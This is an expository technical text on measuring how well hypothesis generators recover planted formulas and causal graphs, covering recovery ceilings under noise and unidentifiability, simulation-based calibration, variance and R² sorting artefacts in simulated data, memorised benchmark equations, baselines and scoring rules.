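They also compared two programs on 40 physics equations. PySR, which evolves formulas by changing and recombining them, recovered 96.5% with five samples per variable and 100% with 80. UDFS, which searches small formulas systematically, recovered all 40 with five. Five samples per variable were evidently enough to identify every equation, so the 3.5% that PySR missed were due to the program rather than the data.

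### Graphs that observation cannot separate

The three graphs from the earlier example, X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, all imply that X gives no further information about Z once Y is known. With linear equations and Gaussian noise, they can produce the same distribution of data, so adding more rows doesn't help tell them apart.

Suppose the tester plants each of the three graphs in the equivalence class equally often, and the data can't distinguish them. Whatever table the generator receives, each graph is equally likely to have produced it. A generator that gets one guess therefore can't average more than one success in three, unless the tester accepts any graph in the class as a recovery. With three guesses, it could list all three graphs and always succeed.

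Experiments raise this limit, but the choice of variable matters. Forcing X to new values singles out only the first graph. The generator still has to guess between the other two, so its best possible success rate is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Forcing Y to new values is better:

| Graph | What changes when the tester forces Y |
|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z only |
| X ← Y ← Z | X only |
| X ← Y → Z | Both X and Z |

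With enough data from this one experiment, an ideal generator would succeed every time. A tester checking whether a generator can propose a particular causal direction should therefore include an experiment that reveals that direction.

### How much noise makes a formula unlearnable

Noise can hide a formula even when no other formula matches it exactly. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, measured how much noise this takes. They drew two formulas from a prior based on how often each mathematical operation appears in a collection of equations. For each dataset of 25 to 400 points, they chose values of two variables at random between −2 and 2, computed y from one of the formulas and added Gaussian noise.

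A program called the Bayesian machine scientist then searched for formulas using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It makes small random changes to an expression tree and accepts or rejects each one, so that over a long run it visits formulas in proportion to their posteriors. The researchers called a formula learnable from a dataset if the program found no other formula with a higher posterior.

For the first formula, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Below a standard deviation of about 0.6, the true formula always had the highest posterior. Above that level, a wrong formula had a higher posterior in some datasets, and above 2, in nearly all of them. Beyond about 3, most of the formulas the program visited were constants or almost as simple. The transition from recoverable to unrecoverable was abrupt, and it occurred at higher noise levels when the datasets were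 larger.

A comparison between the true formula and a constant gives an estimate of where the transition occurs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of data points, and V the variance of the true formula's values over the sampled range. The true formula fits better, which raises the logarithm of its posterior relative to the constant's by about (n/2) × log(1 + V/σ²). Against this, its prior is lower by Δ on the logarithmic scale. It also has k adjustable parameters where the constant has one, which costs it another ((k − 1)/2) × log n. For large n, the gain and the costs balance when the noise is about

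σ = √[V × n / (2Δ + (k − 1) × log n)]

Suppose a formula has V = 1 and three parameters, and the prior makes a constant about 150 times as probable, so that Δ is 5. With 100 points, the formula and the constant are equally plausible at a noise level of about 2.3. With 400 points, that level rises to about 4.3, so four times as much data allows nearly twice as much noise. These levels are upper bounds, because a third formula may become more plausible than the true one at a lower noise level. In the experiments, the bound was close to the actual transition.

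Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that no method can learn the true formula from the data alone above this threshold. They call the true formula learnable when it is the single most plausible one, which matters for a generator that gets one guess. A generator that gets ten could still include a true formula that ranks fourth, so a tester should not excuse every miss above the threshold.

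The limit applies to average performance, so it does not rule out lucky successes either. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) explains that if the tester draws formulas from a known prior, no method performs better on average than one that uses the exact posterior. But a generator that always proposes the same formula will still "recover" it from pure noise whenever the tester happens to plant it.

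Above the transition, the most plausible formula was wrong but still predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed. But the new data came from the same range as the old, so the result is no evidence that a wrong formula is safe to use outside that range.

The form of the data also affects whether a generator can recover the planted hypothesis. Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, studied equations for population growth and for predators and prey. These equations give rates of change, but the data contain only population sizes. When the researchers estimated the rates from differences between neighbouring measurements, the true equations became unlearnable even at low noise levels. When they instead integrated each candidate equation and compared the curve with the measurements, the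 true equations stayed learnable up to very high noise levels. A tester who supplies only estimated rates may therefore unintentionally limit how well any generator can recover the planted equation.

### Deriving the recovery ceiling

If the tester draws the planted hypothesis from the prior and then simulates data from it, each hypothesis's posterior probability is the probability that it was the one planted.

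The earlier coin example, in which one coin in a hundred has two heads, shows why. In 100,000 runs, the tester plants about 1,000 two-headed coins, and all of them land heads ten times in a row. About 97 of the 99,000 fair coins also do. Among the runs with ten heads, the planted coin is therefore two-headed about 91% of the time, which matches the posterior. In general, the prior times the likelihood equals the overall probability of the data times the posterior. Drawing a hypothesis and then its data therefore produces each pair as often as drawing the data first and then a hypothesis from the posterior.

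Now consider an ideal generator that makes N independent draws from the posterior.

1. For a given dataset, let p(h) be the posterior of hypothesis h. This is also the probability that h is the planted hypothesis.
2. One draw misses h with probability 1 − p(h), so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − p(h))^N.
3. If h is the planted hypothesis, the generator recovers it with probability 1 − (1 − p(h))^N.
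4. Averaging over which hypothesis the tester planted gives the ceiling for this dataset:

ceiling = Σ p(h) × [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

The ceiling for the whole test is the average of this number over all datasets.

Suppose four hypotheses have posteriors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With one draw, the ceiling is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 36.5%. With ten draws, it is 93.2%. A generator that samples perfectly from the posterior will miss the planted hypothesis about one time in fifteen, even with ten proposals and only four hypotheses.

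A generator that draws hypotheses independently can miss the planted one because its draws can repeat. A generator that instead lists N different hypotheses, starting with the most probable, recovers the planted one with probability equal to the sum of their posterior probabilities.

| Proposal budget | N independent posterior draws | List of the N most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 50% |
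| 3 | 70.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 93.2% | 100% |

No generator can beat the list on average, so the right-hand column is the upper limit. The sampling ceiling in the middle column is a fairer comparison for generators designed to sample from the posterior, such as GFlowNets. A generator that avoids repeats can legitimately exceed the sampling ceiling.

Hypotheses also vary widely around this average. With ten draws, the hypothesis with a posterior of 0.05 appears only 40% of the time. In the water-supply case, the theory that predicted poison had a posterior of 0.1, so ten draws would include it 65% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 29 draws. A guardrail that must list improbable but dangerous theories needs either many draws or a generator that doesn't repeat theories.

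Testers should report the ceiling next to the recovery rate for each stratum, not just the ratio of the two. Nowak, for example, reports that one part of the aid-allocation model reached 99% of its noise ceiling. Such a ratio is useful for judging the method, but it doesn't show how often the true hypothesis was missing. A generator that reaches a ceiling of 40% is doing as well as possible, yet the true hypothesis is still absent from its list 60% of the time.

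### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians use the same fact about planting to check software that samples from posteriors. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, uses the software to generate posterior draws, and counts how many are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's rank. If the software is correct, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. With nine draws there are ten possible ranks, and each should come up in 10% of the simulations.

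Talts and colleagues warn against checking software with a single planted value. Correct software can give an estimate far from the true value if the simulated data are unusual, while faulty software that greatly overstates the uncertainty can appear to succeed because its wide range includes the true value. For the same reason, a single famous equation makes a poor recovery test.

Ranking formulas requires a number for each one, such as its count of operations. Many formulas have the same count, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) handles ties by choosing a rank at random among the tied positions. The paper also shows that the choice of number determines which faults the check can find. For example, a generator that ignored the data and drew formulas from the prior would pass a check on the count of operations but fail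 one on the likelihood, because the planted formula would usually fit the data much better than the generator's proposals.

The method can also reveal a family of hypotheses that a generator leaves out. Suppose a generator never proposes formulas with logarithms, and the tester scores each formula 1 if it contains a logarithm and 0 if it doesn't. A planted formula with a logarithm ranks above all nine proposals. A planted formula without one ties with all of them and gets a random rank. If 20% of the planted formulas contain logarithms, the planted formula ranks first 28% of the time instead of 10%.

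Calibration and recovery measure different things. A generator that samples from the exact posterior passes the calibration check and reaches the sampling ceiling, but that ceiling may be low because the data are poor. The best possible recovery rate comes from listing the most probable hypotheses, which fails the calibration check because the proposals aren't posterior draws. Talts and colleagues also note that calibration can't show whether the prior includes the hypotheses that matter in the real world.

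### When the planted hypotheses don't match the generator's prior

So far the tester and the generator have used the same prior. In practice, the tester draws the hypotheses to plant from a target population, and the generator has its own prior, often one learned implicitly in training. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over its own prior, so a generator that calculates flawlessly can still do badly on hypotheses drawn from a different distribution.

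Let q(h) be the posterior calculated from the tester's population and p(h) the one calculated from the generator's prior. The probability that N draws from the generator include the planted hypothesis becomes

Σ q(h) × [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

Suppose the generator's posteriors are still 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but the posteriors under the tester's population are 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. With ten draws, the expected recovery rate falls from 93.2% to 63.7%. A mismatch can also make a generator look better than it is. If the tester plants only the hypothesis to which the generator gives the highest posterior, the rate rises to 99.9%. A benchmark of famous equations could similarly inflate the score of a generator trained on textbooks.

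If the tester chose the population because it represents the hypotheses that matter, the ceiling should use q. An ideal generator using q would reach 93.2%, so the loss of almost 30 percentage points is a real gap in coverage, even though it comes from the generator's assumptions rather than its search. If the tester chose the planted hypotheses for convenience, the same loss may be a poor guide to how the generator would perform in use.

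More data usually reduces the effect of the mismatch. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that the likelihood becomes more decisive as data accumulate while the prior stays fixed, so the prior eventually stops mattering if it gave the true hypothesis some probability. More data doesn't help within an equivalence class. If a generator strongly favors X → Y → Z over the two graphs that observational data can't distinguish from it, a million more rows of such data won't change that.

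A tester interested in one dataset may want to plant only hypotheses that are plausible for it. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts calibration checks in this way, testing whether inference works given the observed data. For a recovery test, the plausible hypotheses would have to come from a source other than the generator, because otherwise the planted set would omit any hypothesis the generator overlooks.

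### Estimating the ceiling without the full posterior

For most hypothesis languages, nobody can calculate the posterior of every hypothesis. But the tester knows which hypothesis was planted, and can estimate the sampling ceiling by finding that hypothesis's posterior, p*, in each of many datasets and averaging 1 − (1 − p*)^N. This doesn't require a sum over all the hypotheses, because planting from the target population already selects each one as often as it occurs there.

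The tester finds p* by dividing the planted hypothesis's weight by the total weight of all the hypotheses. A hypothesis's weight is its prior times its average likelihood over its possible parameter values. For formulas with bell-shaped noise, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use a standard approximation to the logarithm of this weight. They take the logarithm of the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, subtract ((k + 1)/2) × log n, and add the logarithm of the prior. The 1 in k + 1 accounts for the unknown noise level.

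The total is harder to compute because it includes every rival. In a small enough language, the tester can score them all, as Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues did with a restricted set of polynomials. In a larger language, the tester can collect rivals from long MCMC runs, other generators' proposals, and small changes to the planted hypothesis. Missing any rivals makes the total too small and p* too large, so the estimated ceiling is too high and the generator looks worse than it is.

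The absolute limit is simpler to estimate. If the tester finds N or more rivals with more weight than the planted hypothesis, even an ideal list of N would leave it out. The tester can therefore estimate the limit as the share of datasets in which they find fewer than N such rivals. This estimate also errs on the high side if the search was incomplete. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues' test of learnability is the case where N is one.

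Real generators provide an estimate of the absolute limit from below, because the limit must be at least as high as the best expected recovery rate any of them achieves with the same budget. UDFS showed in this way that the 40 physics equations were recoverable from five samples per variable. If the estimates from above and below are 90% and 85%, the tester knows the limit well enough for most purposes, but if they are 90% and 30%, the tester can't tell whether the data or the generators cause most of the misses.

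A neural network can also learn to approximate the posterior from many simulated pairs of hypotheses and data, as in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026). In one of the paper's examples, noise at small values of x made a square root about as plausible as the true logarithm. As the number of possible components grew, identifying the exact model became harder, but the true model usually remained among a small set of plausible candidates. This suggests that even a modest increase in the proposal budget can raise the ceiling considerably. The network may itself be wrong in some cases, so the tester should check its calibration before relying on its posteriors.

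When none of these estimates is precise enough, the tester can generate two datasets from each planted hypothesis. The first has the noise, range and sample size expected in real use, and the tester estimates coverage only from the recovery rate on these first datasets. The second has a large sample, little measurement noise, a wide range and, for causal models, experiments on every variable. If the generator misses a hypothesis on the first dataset but finds it on the second, poor data probably explain the miss. If it misses the hypothesis on both, the more likely explanation is that it can't propose that hypothesis.

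## Removing clues that give the planted hypothesis away

A simulator can leave patterns in its data that reveal the planted hypothesis but may not appear in real data. A generator that exploits these patterns will recover more hypotheses in the test than it would on real data, so the tester will overestimate the generator's coverage.

The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z show how easily this happens. The earlier limit of one success in three applies when they produce identical data. With linear equations and Gaussian noise, that happens only if the noise levels and arrow weights differ between the graphs in the right way. (An arrow's weight is how much the effect changes when the cause rises by one unit.) Suppose the simulator gives every arrow a weight of 1 and every variable its own noise with a variance of 1. In X → Y → Z, X is just noise, so its variance is 1. Y is X plus more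 noise, so its variance is 2. Z's variance is 3, so sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance gives the causal order.

The variances of X, Y and Z are 3, 2 and 1 in one of the other two graphs, and 2, 1 and 2 in the other. The variable without a cause always has the lowest variance, and it is a different variable in each graph, so a generator can identify the planted graph every time from the variances alone.

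### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald named this pattern varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). It is the share of directed paths in the true graph that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they started from, with ties counting as half. The chain X → Y → Z has three directed paths (X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z through Y), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. At 0.5, variance gives no information about the causal order.

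Standard simulations draw the weights and noise levels at random, but effects still tend to vary more than their causes. A typical simulator draws each weight between 0.5 and 2 and gives it a random sign. Two thirds of these weights have an absolute value above 1, which guarantees that the effect varies more than the cause if nothing else connects them. With a smaller weight, the effect's own noise often adds enough variance to produce the same result. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear models that Reisach and colleagues simulated with 10 to 50 variables, and above 0.71 in common non-linear models.

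To find out how much this mattered, they wrote a deliberately simple baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from all the earlier ones with a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and draws an arrow for every nonzero coefficient. Sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that adjust the strengths of all possible arrows together.

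NOTEARS benefits from the pattern because it minimises squared prediction error. For just X and Y from the chain, an arrow from X to Y gives a total error of 2, made up of 1 for X, which nothing predicts, and 1 for the part of Y that X can't predict. An arrow from Y to X gives errors of 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, a total of 2.5, so the correct direction has the lower error. If X is instead recorded in units a tenth of the size, its variance becomes 100. The total error is then 101 for the correct direction and 52 for the wrong one, so the wrong direction has the lower error even though only the units have changed.

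The obvious fix is to standardise the data by shifting and rescaling each variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both directions in the example then have the same error, 1.5. Three methods that had excellent results on the raw data did far worse on standardised data: NOTEARS, the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise levels, and a greedy search that also minimises squared error. NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer found even the right equivalence class, and sortnregress did no better than a random order. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise levels improved, probably because the raw variances had pushed it towards backward arrows.

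### What rescaling leaves behind

Standardising the finished data doesn't remove every clue. In the chain, the correlation between X and Y is 0.71 and the correlation between Y and Z is 0.82. The second is higher because noise makes up half of Y's variance but only a third of Z's, and rescaling changes neither share. The 2021 paper describes a rule that picks the direction in which correlations grow, and the rule beats chance on standardised chains.

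Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended this idea to other graphs. They defined R²-sortability like varsortability, but replaced variance with R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables can predict. In the three-variable chain, R² is 0.5 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.67 for Z. Sorting by R² puts Y and Z in the wrong order because Y can be predicted from two neighbours and Z from only one. But in a chain of ten variables with the same weights and noise, R²-sortability is 0.9.

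They simulated 1,000 linear models with 20 variables each and standardised the data. A baseline that sorts by R² beat the PC algorithm when R²-sortability was close to 1, and it matched or beat a fast version of GES. In graphs with a few highly connected variables, the baseline beat both at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability.

The strength of the pattern depends largely on the distribution of weights. If the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is above zero, variance keeps growing along a chain and the share due to each variable's own noise shrinks towards zero. After standardisation, variables far down a long chain are then almost exact copies of their causes. For weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, as in a typical simulator, the average is about 0.16. Smaller weights weaken the pattern, but they also make links between distant variables hard to detect.

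### Standardising inside the simulator

In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024), Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues proposed rescaling each variable before the simulator uses it to compute any others. They call the result an internally standardised structural causal model. In the chain, the simulator rescales Y to a variance of 1 before adding the noise for Z, so Z has the same proportion of noise as Y.

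The three graphs from the start of the section, with all weights and noise variances equal to 1, show the effect of each repair:

| Planted graph | Raw variances of X, Y, Z | Correlations X–Y and Y–Z, standardised at the end | The same correlations, standardised internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 1, 2, 3 | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 3, 2, 1 | 0.82, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| X ← Y → Z | 2, 1, 2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |

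Standardising at the end makes all the variances equal, but a generator that has learned how the simulator sets its weights can still identify each graph from the correlations. Internal standardisation makes the three graphs produce the same data, so the generator can again do no better than one success in three.

Ormaniec and colleagues proved more general versions of both results for graphs that contain no loops even ignoring the arrows' directions. If every weight is larger than 1 in absolute value and the noise levels are equal, data standardised at the end reveal all but at most one of the directions in each connected group of arrows that observation should leave undecided. With internal standardisation and Gaussian noise, knowing the weights reveals no extra directions.

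The second result doesn't hold for every graph with loops of that kind, and the paper gives a counterexample with three variables. Internal standardisation also doesn't guarantee an R²-sortability of 0.5, although the values stayed close to 0.5 for the graphs and weights that benchmarks commonly use. A tester who uses this method should still measure both kinds of sortability on the finished data. If the test includes experiments, the simulator should reuse the scaling factors from the observational data when it generates the experimental data, as the paper recommends.

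In experiments, AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated causal models, did worse on internally standardised data than on data standardised after generation. It may have learned to rely on the growing correlations in its training data. But the internally standardised data were also unfamiliar to it, which could explain some of the drop.

NOTEARS did better on internally standardised data than on data standardised at the end, and so did PC and GES on large graphs. Standardising at the end leaves so little noise in the later variables that it breaks assumptions these methods make. A simulator's quirks can therefore lower a recovery rate as well as raise it.

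### Whether real data contain the same patterns

Someone could object that these repairs remove useful evidence. If effects in real data tend to be more predictable than their causes, a generator that uses this pattern is reasoning well, and a test without the pattern will underestimate the generator's coverage.

This objection is weak for variance, because variance depends on the choice of units. Even with shared units, variance need not increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target. With both distances in centimetres, the effect could still vary less than the cause. Reisach and colleagues also measured varsortability in a well-known dataset on signalling between proteins and found it was 0.57, close to chance.

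R² doesn't depend on units, and here the same protein data give the objection some support. The 2023 paper found an R²-sortability of 0.82, well above chance. But sorting by R² didn't help much. The paper counted the intervention effects that each method's graph would predict wrongly, averaged over 30 resampled versions of the data. Sorting by R² led to 48 errors and the PC algorithm to 44, while a random order and a graph with no arrows each led to 53.

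The pattern may also be weaker in some real systems. Ormaniec and colleagues point out that the usual simulators can't represent a process that stays stable over time, because they would make each step more predictable than the last. Reisach and colleagues call the typical R²-sortability of real data an open problem, and one dataset with 11 variables and 17 arrows isn't enough to settle it.

A collection of real datasets from the intended field of use, with causal graphs that researchers have established by experiment, would settle this. Possible sources include gene-disruption studies and laboratory devices with controllable parts. The tester would measure R²-sortability in each dataset and set the simulator to produce a similar range. The choice of variables would also matter, since measuring only the early or late stages of a process could change the pattern. If the real values were around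 0.8, a test at 0.5 would be unfairly hard, and if they were around 0.5, a test at 0.8 would be too easy.

Until then, a tester can run the generator on data with and without the pattern and report both recovery rates. If the rates are, for example, 80% and 45%, the estimate of coverage depends heavily on an untested assumption.

### Famous equations

The variable names give away a famous equation. A language model that sees columns called "mass 1", "mass 2", "distance" and "force" can write down Newton's law of gravitation without reading the data. Recovering the law shows that the model remembers it, but gives little evidence that it could find an unfamiliar one.

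In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory. They made 111 of these by solving equations from the Feynman database for a different variable. For example, kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity, so a transformed problem could give energy and mass and ask for velocity. They kept the new equations within the originals' range of sizes and removed any that a language model could solve without data.

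The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemistry problem, for example, could combine a standard term for a substance that decays in proportion to its amount with an unusual term that rises and then levels off or falls. GPT-4o suggested both kinds of term and checked whether the result was new, and two experts checked whether it was plausible. Two of the three tested models also came from OpenAI, so they could have shared blind spots with GPT-4o.

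The best system, which used GPT-4o-mini, got the right form of equation for 31.5% of the transformed problems. The other models were GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The comparison with the original Feynman equations is more useful for designing a test. The original equations were substantially easier to find, even when the expression trees were the same size. The likely reason is that the models had memorized them, although solving for another variable can also introduce roots and fractions that are harder to find.

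Some clues remained despite the filter, as GPT-4o-mini solved 7.2% of the transformed problems from their descriptions alone. *A-SR* (2026), which introduces an equation-finding system and tests it on this benchmark, warns that transformed equations can keep recognisable pieces of the originals and that the descriptions still give useful hints.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the physical laws themselves. According to *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), gravity in one of its altered worlds weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, so a model that recites the textbook law will be wrong. The generator chooses its own experiments, and the hidden law may be part of a larger system with other equations. The benchmark has nine altered laws in each of 12 areas of physics and places each law in three systems, so its 324 tasks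 cover only 108 laws.

Frontier language models could find some of these laws, but their success fell sharply as the systems became more complex, and they were extremely sensitive to noise. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tests newer models on the benchmark, including several Google Gemini models, but runs every task without noise, so high scores wouldn't show that newer models have overcome this sensitivity.

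Altered laws can also become predictable. A generator that has learned that tests change the exponents in famous equations could use its proposal budget on Newton's law of gravitation with powers of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. *NewtonBench* also supplies the relevant variables, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes, so it can't show whether a generator tends to overlook variables. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes a similar criticism of recent physics benchmarks and places its generators in hand-designed worlds with unusual force laws.

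### Trivial baselines

The tester should run very simple baselines alongside the generator. In causal discovery, these include sorting the variables by variance, sorting them by R², regression in a random order, and an empty graph. For a language model, they include prompting it with the variable names and description but no data. Each baseline should get as many proposals as the generator, because several attempts at a random order are more likely to succeed than one.

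Such baselines can be hard to beat. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 methods on 1,000 synthetic causal models. Regression in a random order had an average F1 of 0.28, the same as NOTEARS and the related method DAGMA, and above LiNGAM's 0.21. But it had 218 wrong arrows, against 110 or fewer for each of the other three. A tester who reported only F1 would have concluded that those three methods were no better than a random order, and one who reported only wrong arrows would have missed how close their F1 scores were to the baseline's.

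FoundCause, which was pretrained on large collections of causal models, had the highest F1 on the synthetic models, at 0.62. Li and colleagues warn that pretrained methods' scores may partly reflect similarities between the training and test simulators. Comparing these scores with a trivial baseline's can't reveal this, because the baseline has no training data.

### Renamed and permuted variables

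Replacing variable names like "mass 1" and "distance" with neutral labels such as v1 and v2 shows how much a generator depends on names. The tester should also remove the same information from the task description. *PhysGym*, a benchmark for physics discovery, controls how much prior knowledge the generator receives.

The order of the columns can also be a clue. Testers often draw a random causal graph by allowing arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, then shuffling the variables. If they forget to shuffle, the table's columns stay in causal order from left to right, which a generator can exploit. Testers can easily check for this by running the generator on several random orders of the same columns, since its proposals shouldn't depend on the order. They can check for clues in the variances in a similar way, by changing the units at random.

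Column names can be a fair advantage. A generator used in a hospital will see from its name that a column contains a drug's dose, and its medical knowledge may help it suggest a sensible mechanism. Suppose it recovers 65% of the planted hypotheses with the original names and 45% with neutral ones. The 65% may be accurate for hypotheses as familiar as the planted ones, but it is probably too high for unpublished ones, because part of the 20-point difference may come from recalling published answers.

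### Datasets with nothing planted

The tester can also remove the planted relationship and leave everything else in place. For a formula, this means shuffling the outcomes among the rows while keeping the names and descriptions. If the generator still proposes the original formula for 20% of the datasets, it can produce those formulas without evidence from the data. It may have recognised the problem, or it may propose the same common formulas every time.

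For more complicated hypotheses, shuffling can remove too much. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM GerryMandering* with methods for finding biases in language models. They looked for interactions, in which a model treats people with two characteristics differently from what the separate effects of those characteristics would predict. A common criterion reports an interaction when a group is further from the average than either characteristic alone would put it. But a group can meet this criterion even when the effects simply add up. If one characteristic adds three points to a model's rating of anxiety and the other adds four to its rating of depression, a person with both is five points from the baseline by Pythagoras' theorem, which is further than either characteristic alone would put them.

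The researchers built 150 datasets that kept the separate effects but contained no interactions. The common criterion, with the usual test based on shuffled labels, produced an average of 66.1 false interactions among the 738 groups in each dataset. Shuffling the labels destroys the separate effects as well as any interaction, so those effects alone could make a group look unusual. The researchers' own method, which compares each group with the sum of the separate effects, produced an average of 0.09. When they planted interactions of known size, their method recovered 84% of them, and the common criterion recovered 32% even with a better statistical test. A tester who plants an interaction should build a control that keeps each variable's separate effect.

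A control with nothing planted can reveal whether a theory generator is biased toward strange hypotheses, even though false proposals matter less for a generator. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes 14 rooms that each change one physical law and one room where ordinary physics applies and a grey tile is only decoration. A generator that proposes only strange laws for the ordinary room has probably learned that tests contain strange laws, and it would miss ordinary explanations in real use.

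### Fresh mechanisms

Once a benchmark is public, later generators may train on it. Generating new rows of data gives little protection because the answers stay the same, and changing only the numbers in a mechanism gives little more. If a generator has memorised that customers leave when too many days have passed since their last purchase, it only has to estimate a new cut-off.

Li and colleagues released only half of their 1,200 causal models, and plan to publish the rest gradually while adding new ones. ERBench, the equation benchmark, also has a secret test set. Keeping answers secret prevents a generator from memorising them, but the hidden models may come from the same simulator as the public ones. A generator trained on that simulator could learn the patterns in its output without seeing any test answers, and a neural generator may copy expressions from its training data.

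The tester can measure the effect of publication by writing new mechanisms with the same mix of strata and effect strengths as the published ones. If a generator recovers 65% of 200 published mechanisms and 50% of 200 new ones, the difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In that case, the tester should estimate coverage from the new mechanisms alone.

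## Deciding whether a proposal counts as a recovery

Once the generator has finished, the tester has to decide whether it found the planted hypothesis. "Found" can mean that the generator considered the hypothesis at any point in its search, proposed it in the list it handed over, or selected it as its final answer.

Suppose a tester plants 100 formulas, and the generator considers 80 of them, proposes 65 and selects 40. The recovery rate is 65%, though it would be 40% on a benchmark that scores only final answers. The generator never considered 20 of the formulas, which points to a gap in its search. It considered another 15 but didn't propose them, and it might recover some of these if it were allowed more proposals. The 25 that it proposed but didn't select still count as recovered, because the later step will rank the list again, perhaps with new data.

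Many benchmarks in symbolic regression score only the final answer. Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding*, tested a program that could examine up to two million formulas per run. They counted a run as a success only if the best formula it found was equivalent to the planted one. Scoring only the best formula makes little difference with exact data, because the planted formula fits perfectly and ranks first if the search reaches it. With noisy data, a longer formula can fit some of the noise and rank above the planted one.

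PySR, the evolutionary program from the earlier comparison, returns a list of formulas that trade accuracy against complexity. By default, it selects the one with the greatest improvement in fit for the added complexity. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) didn't rely on this choice, because the default score would probably favor simple equations that miss weaker effects. The study kept four equations per experiment and required each to fit better than the best existing formula. A tester measuring coverage should likewise look through the whole list.

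If the list is ranked, the tester can record where the planted formula first appears. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026) calls this the "ground-truth hit" and uses it to compare ways of ranking candidates. Suppose four of five planted formulas first appear at positions 1, 1, 3 and 8 in their lists, and the fifth never appears. The recovery rate is then 40% if the tester counts only the first proposal in each list, 60% for the first three and 80% for the first ten.

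Few programs record every candidate they try, but some record a large share. An optional mode of the system in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) merges duplicate formulas at the end of the search, freezes the archive of candidates, and only then scores them on data that the search never used. A tester could look for the planted formula in both the frozen archive and the final answer to distinguish failures of search from failures of selection.

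### Budgets and units

A recovery rate should be reported with the proposal budget, because a generator can raise its rate by proposing more. *Searching for What Matters*, the OpenHypBench paper, therefore also compares methods at equal budgets of up to 25 proposals per dataset. The search budget matters too but is harder to equalise. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that a limit on function evaluations was hard to apply to methods with very different running times. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to standardise the time and computing resources that each method gets.

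Researchers also need to specify whether a recovery rate counts runs or problems, because many generators make random choices and are run several times on each problem. Mundhenk and colleagues report results for the twelve Nguyen formulas, with 100 runs on each. Genetic programming, which evolves formulas, succeeded in 60.1% of its runs, and a neural network trained with a basic form of reinforcement learning succeeded in 46.7%. But the network found eleven of the twelve formulas at least once, while genetic programming found ten. A difference of one formula is too small to show which method has better coverage, but the success rates across runs clearly don't settle it either.

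A generator may find some formulas only after many runs. Mundhenk and colleagues recovered two of their own test formulas about once in every few hundred runs. If the chance is 1 in 300 per run, the generator has an 8% chance of finding the formula in 25 runs and a 63% chance in 300. The tester should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, pool their proposals, and count each planted hypothesis once. More runs also can't replace more hypotheses, because a hundred runs on each of twelve formulas give 1,200 results but still test the generator on only twelve formulas.

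### When two formulas count as the same

SRBench, a widely used benchmark for symbolic regression, has 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). For the known formulas, its developers count a proposal as a recovery if it differs from the original only by a constant offset or factor. To check this, they simplify the difference and the ratio of the two formulas with the computer-algebra program SymPy and see whether either is a constant.

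This rule accepts some large errors and rejects some small ones. If the planted formula is 2x + 3, the rule accepts 2x + 10 and 20x + 30 but rejects 2.1x + 3, which is by far the closest of the three for x between 0 and 10. That may be reasonable if the tester cares about the shape of a law. But if a guardrail used a toxicity formula with a constant ten times too small, it could allow a lethal dose, so a tester with that use in mind should also require the constants to match within a stated tolerance.

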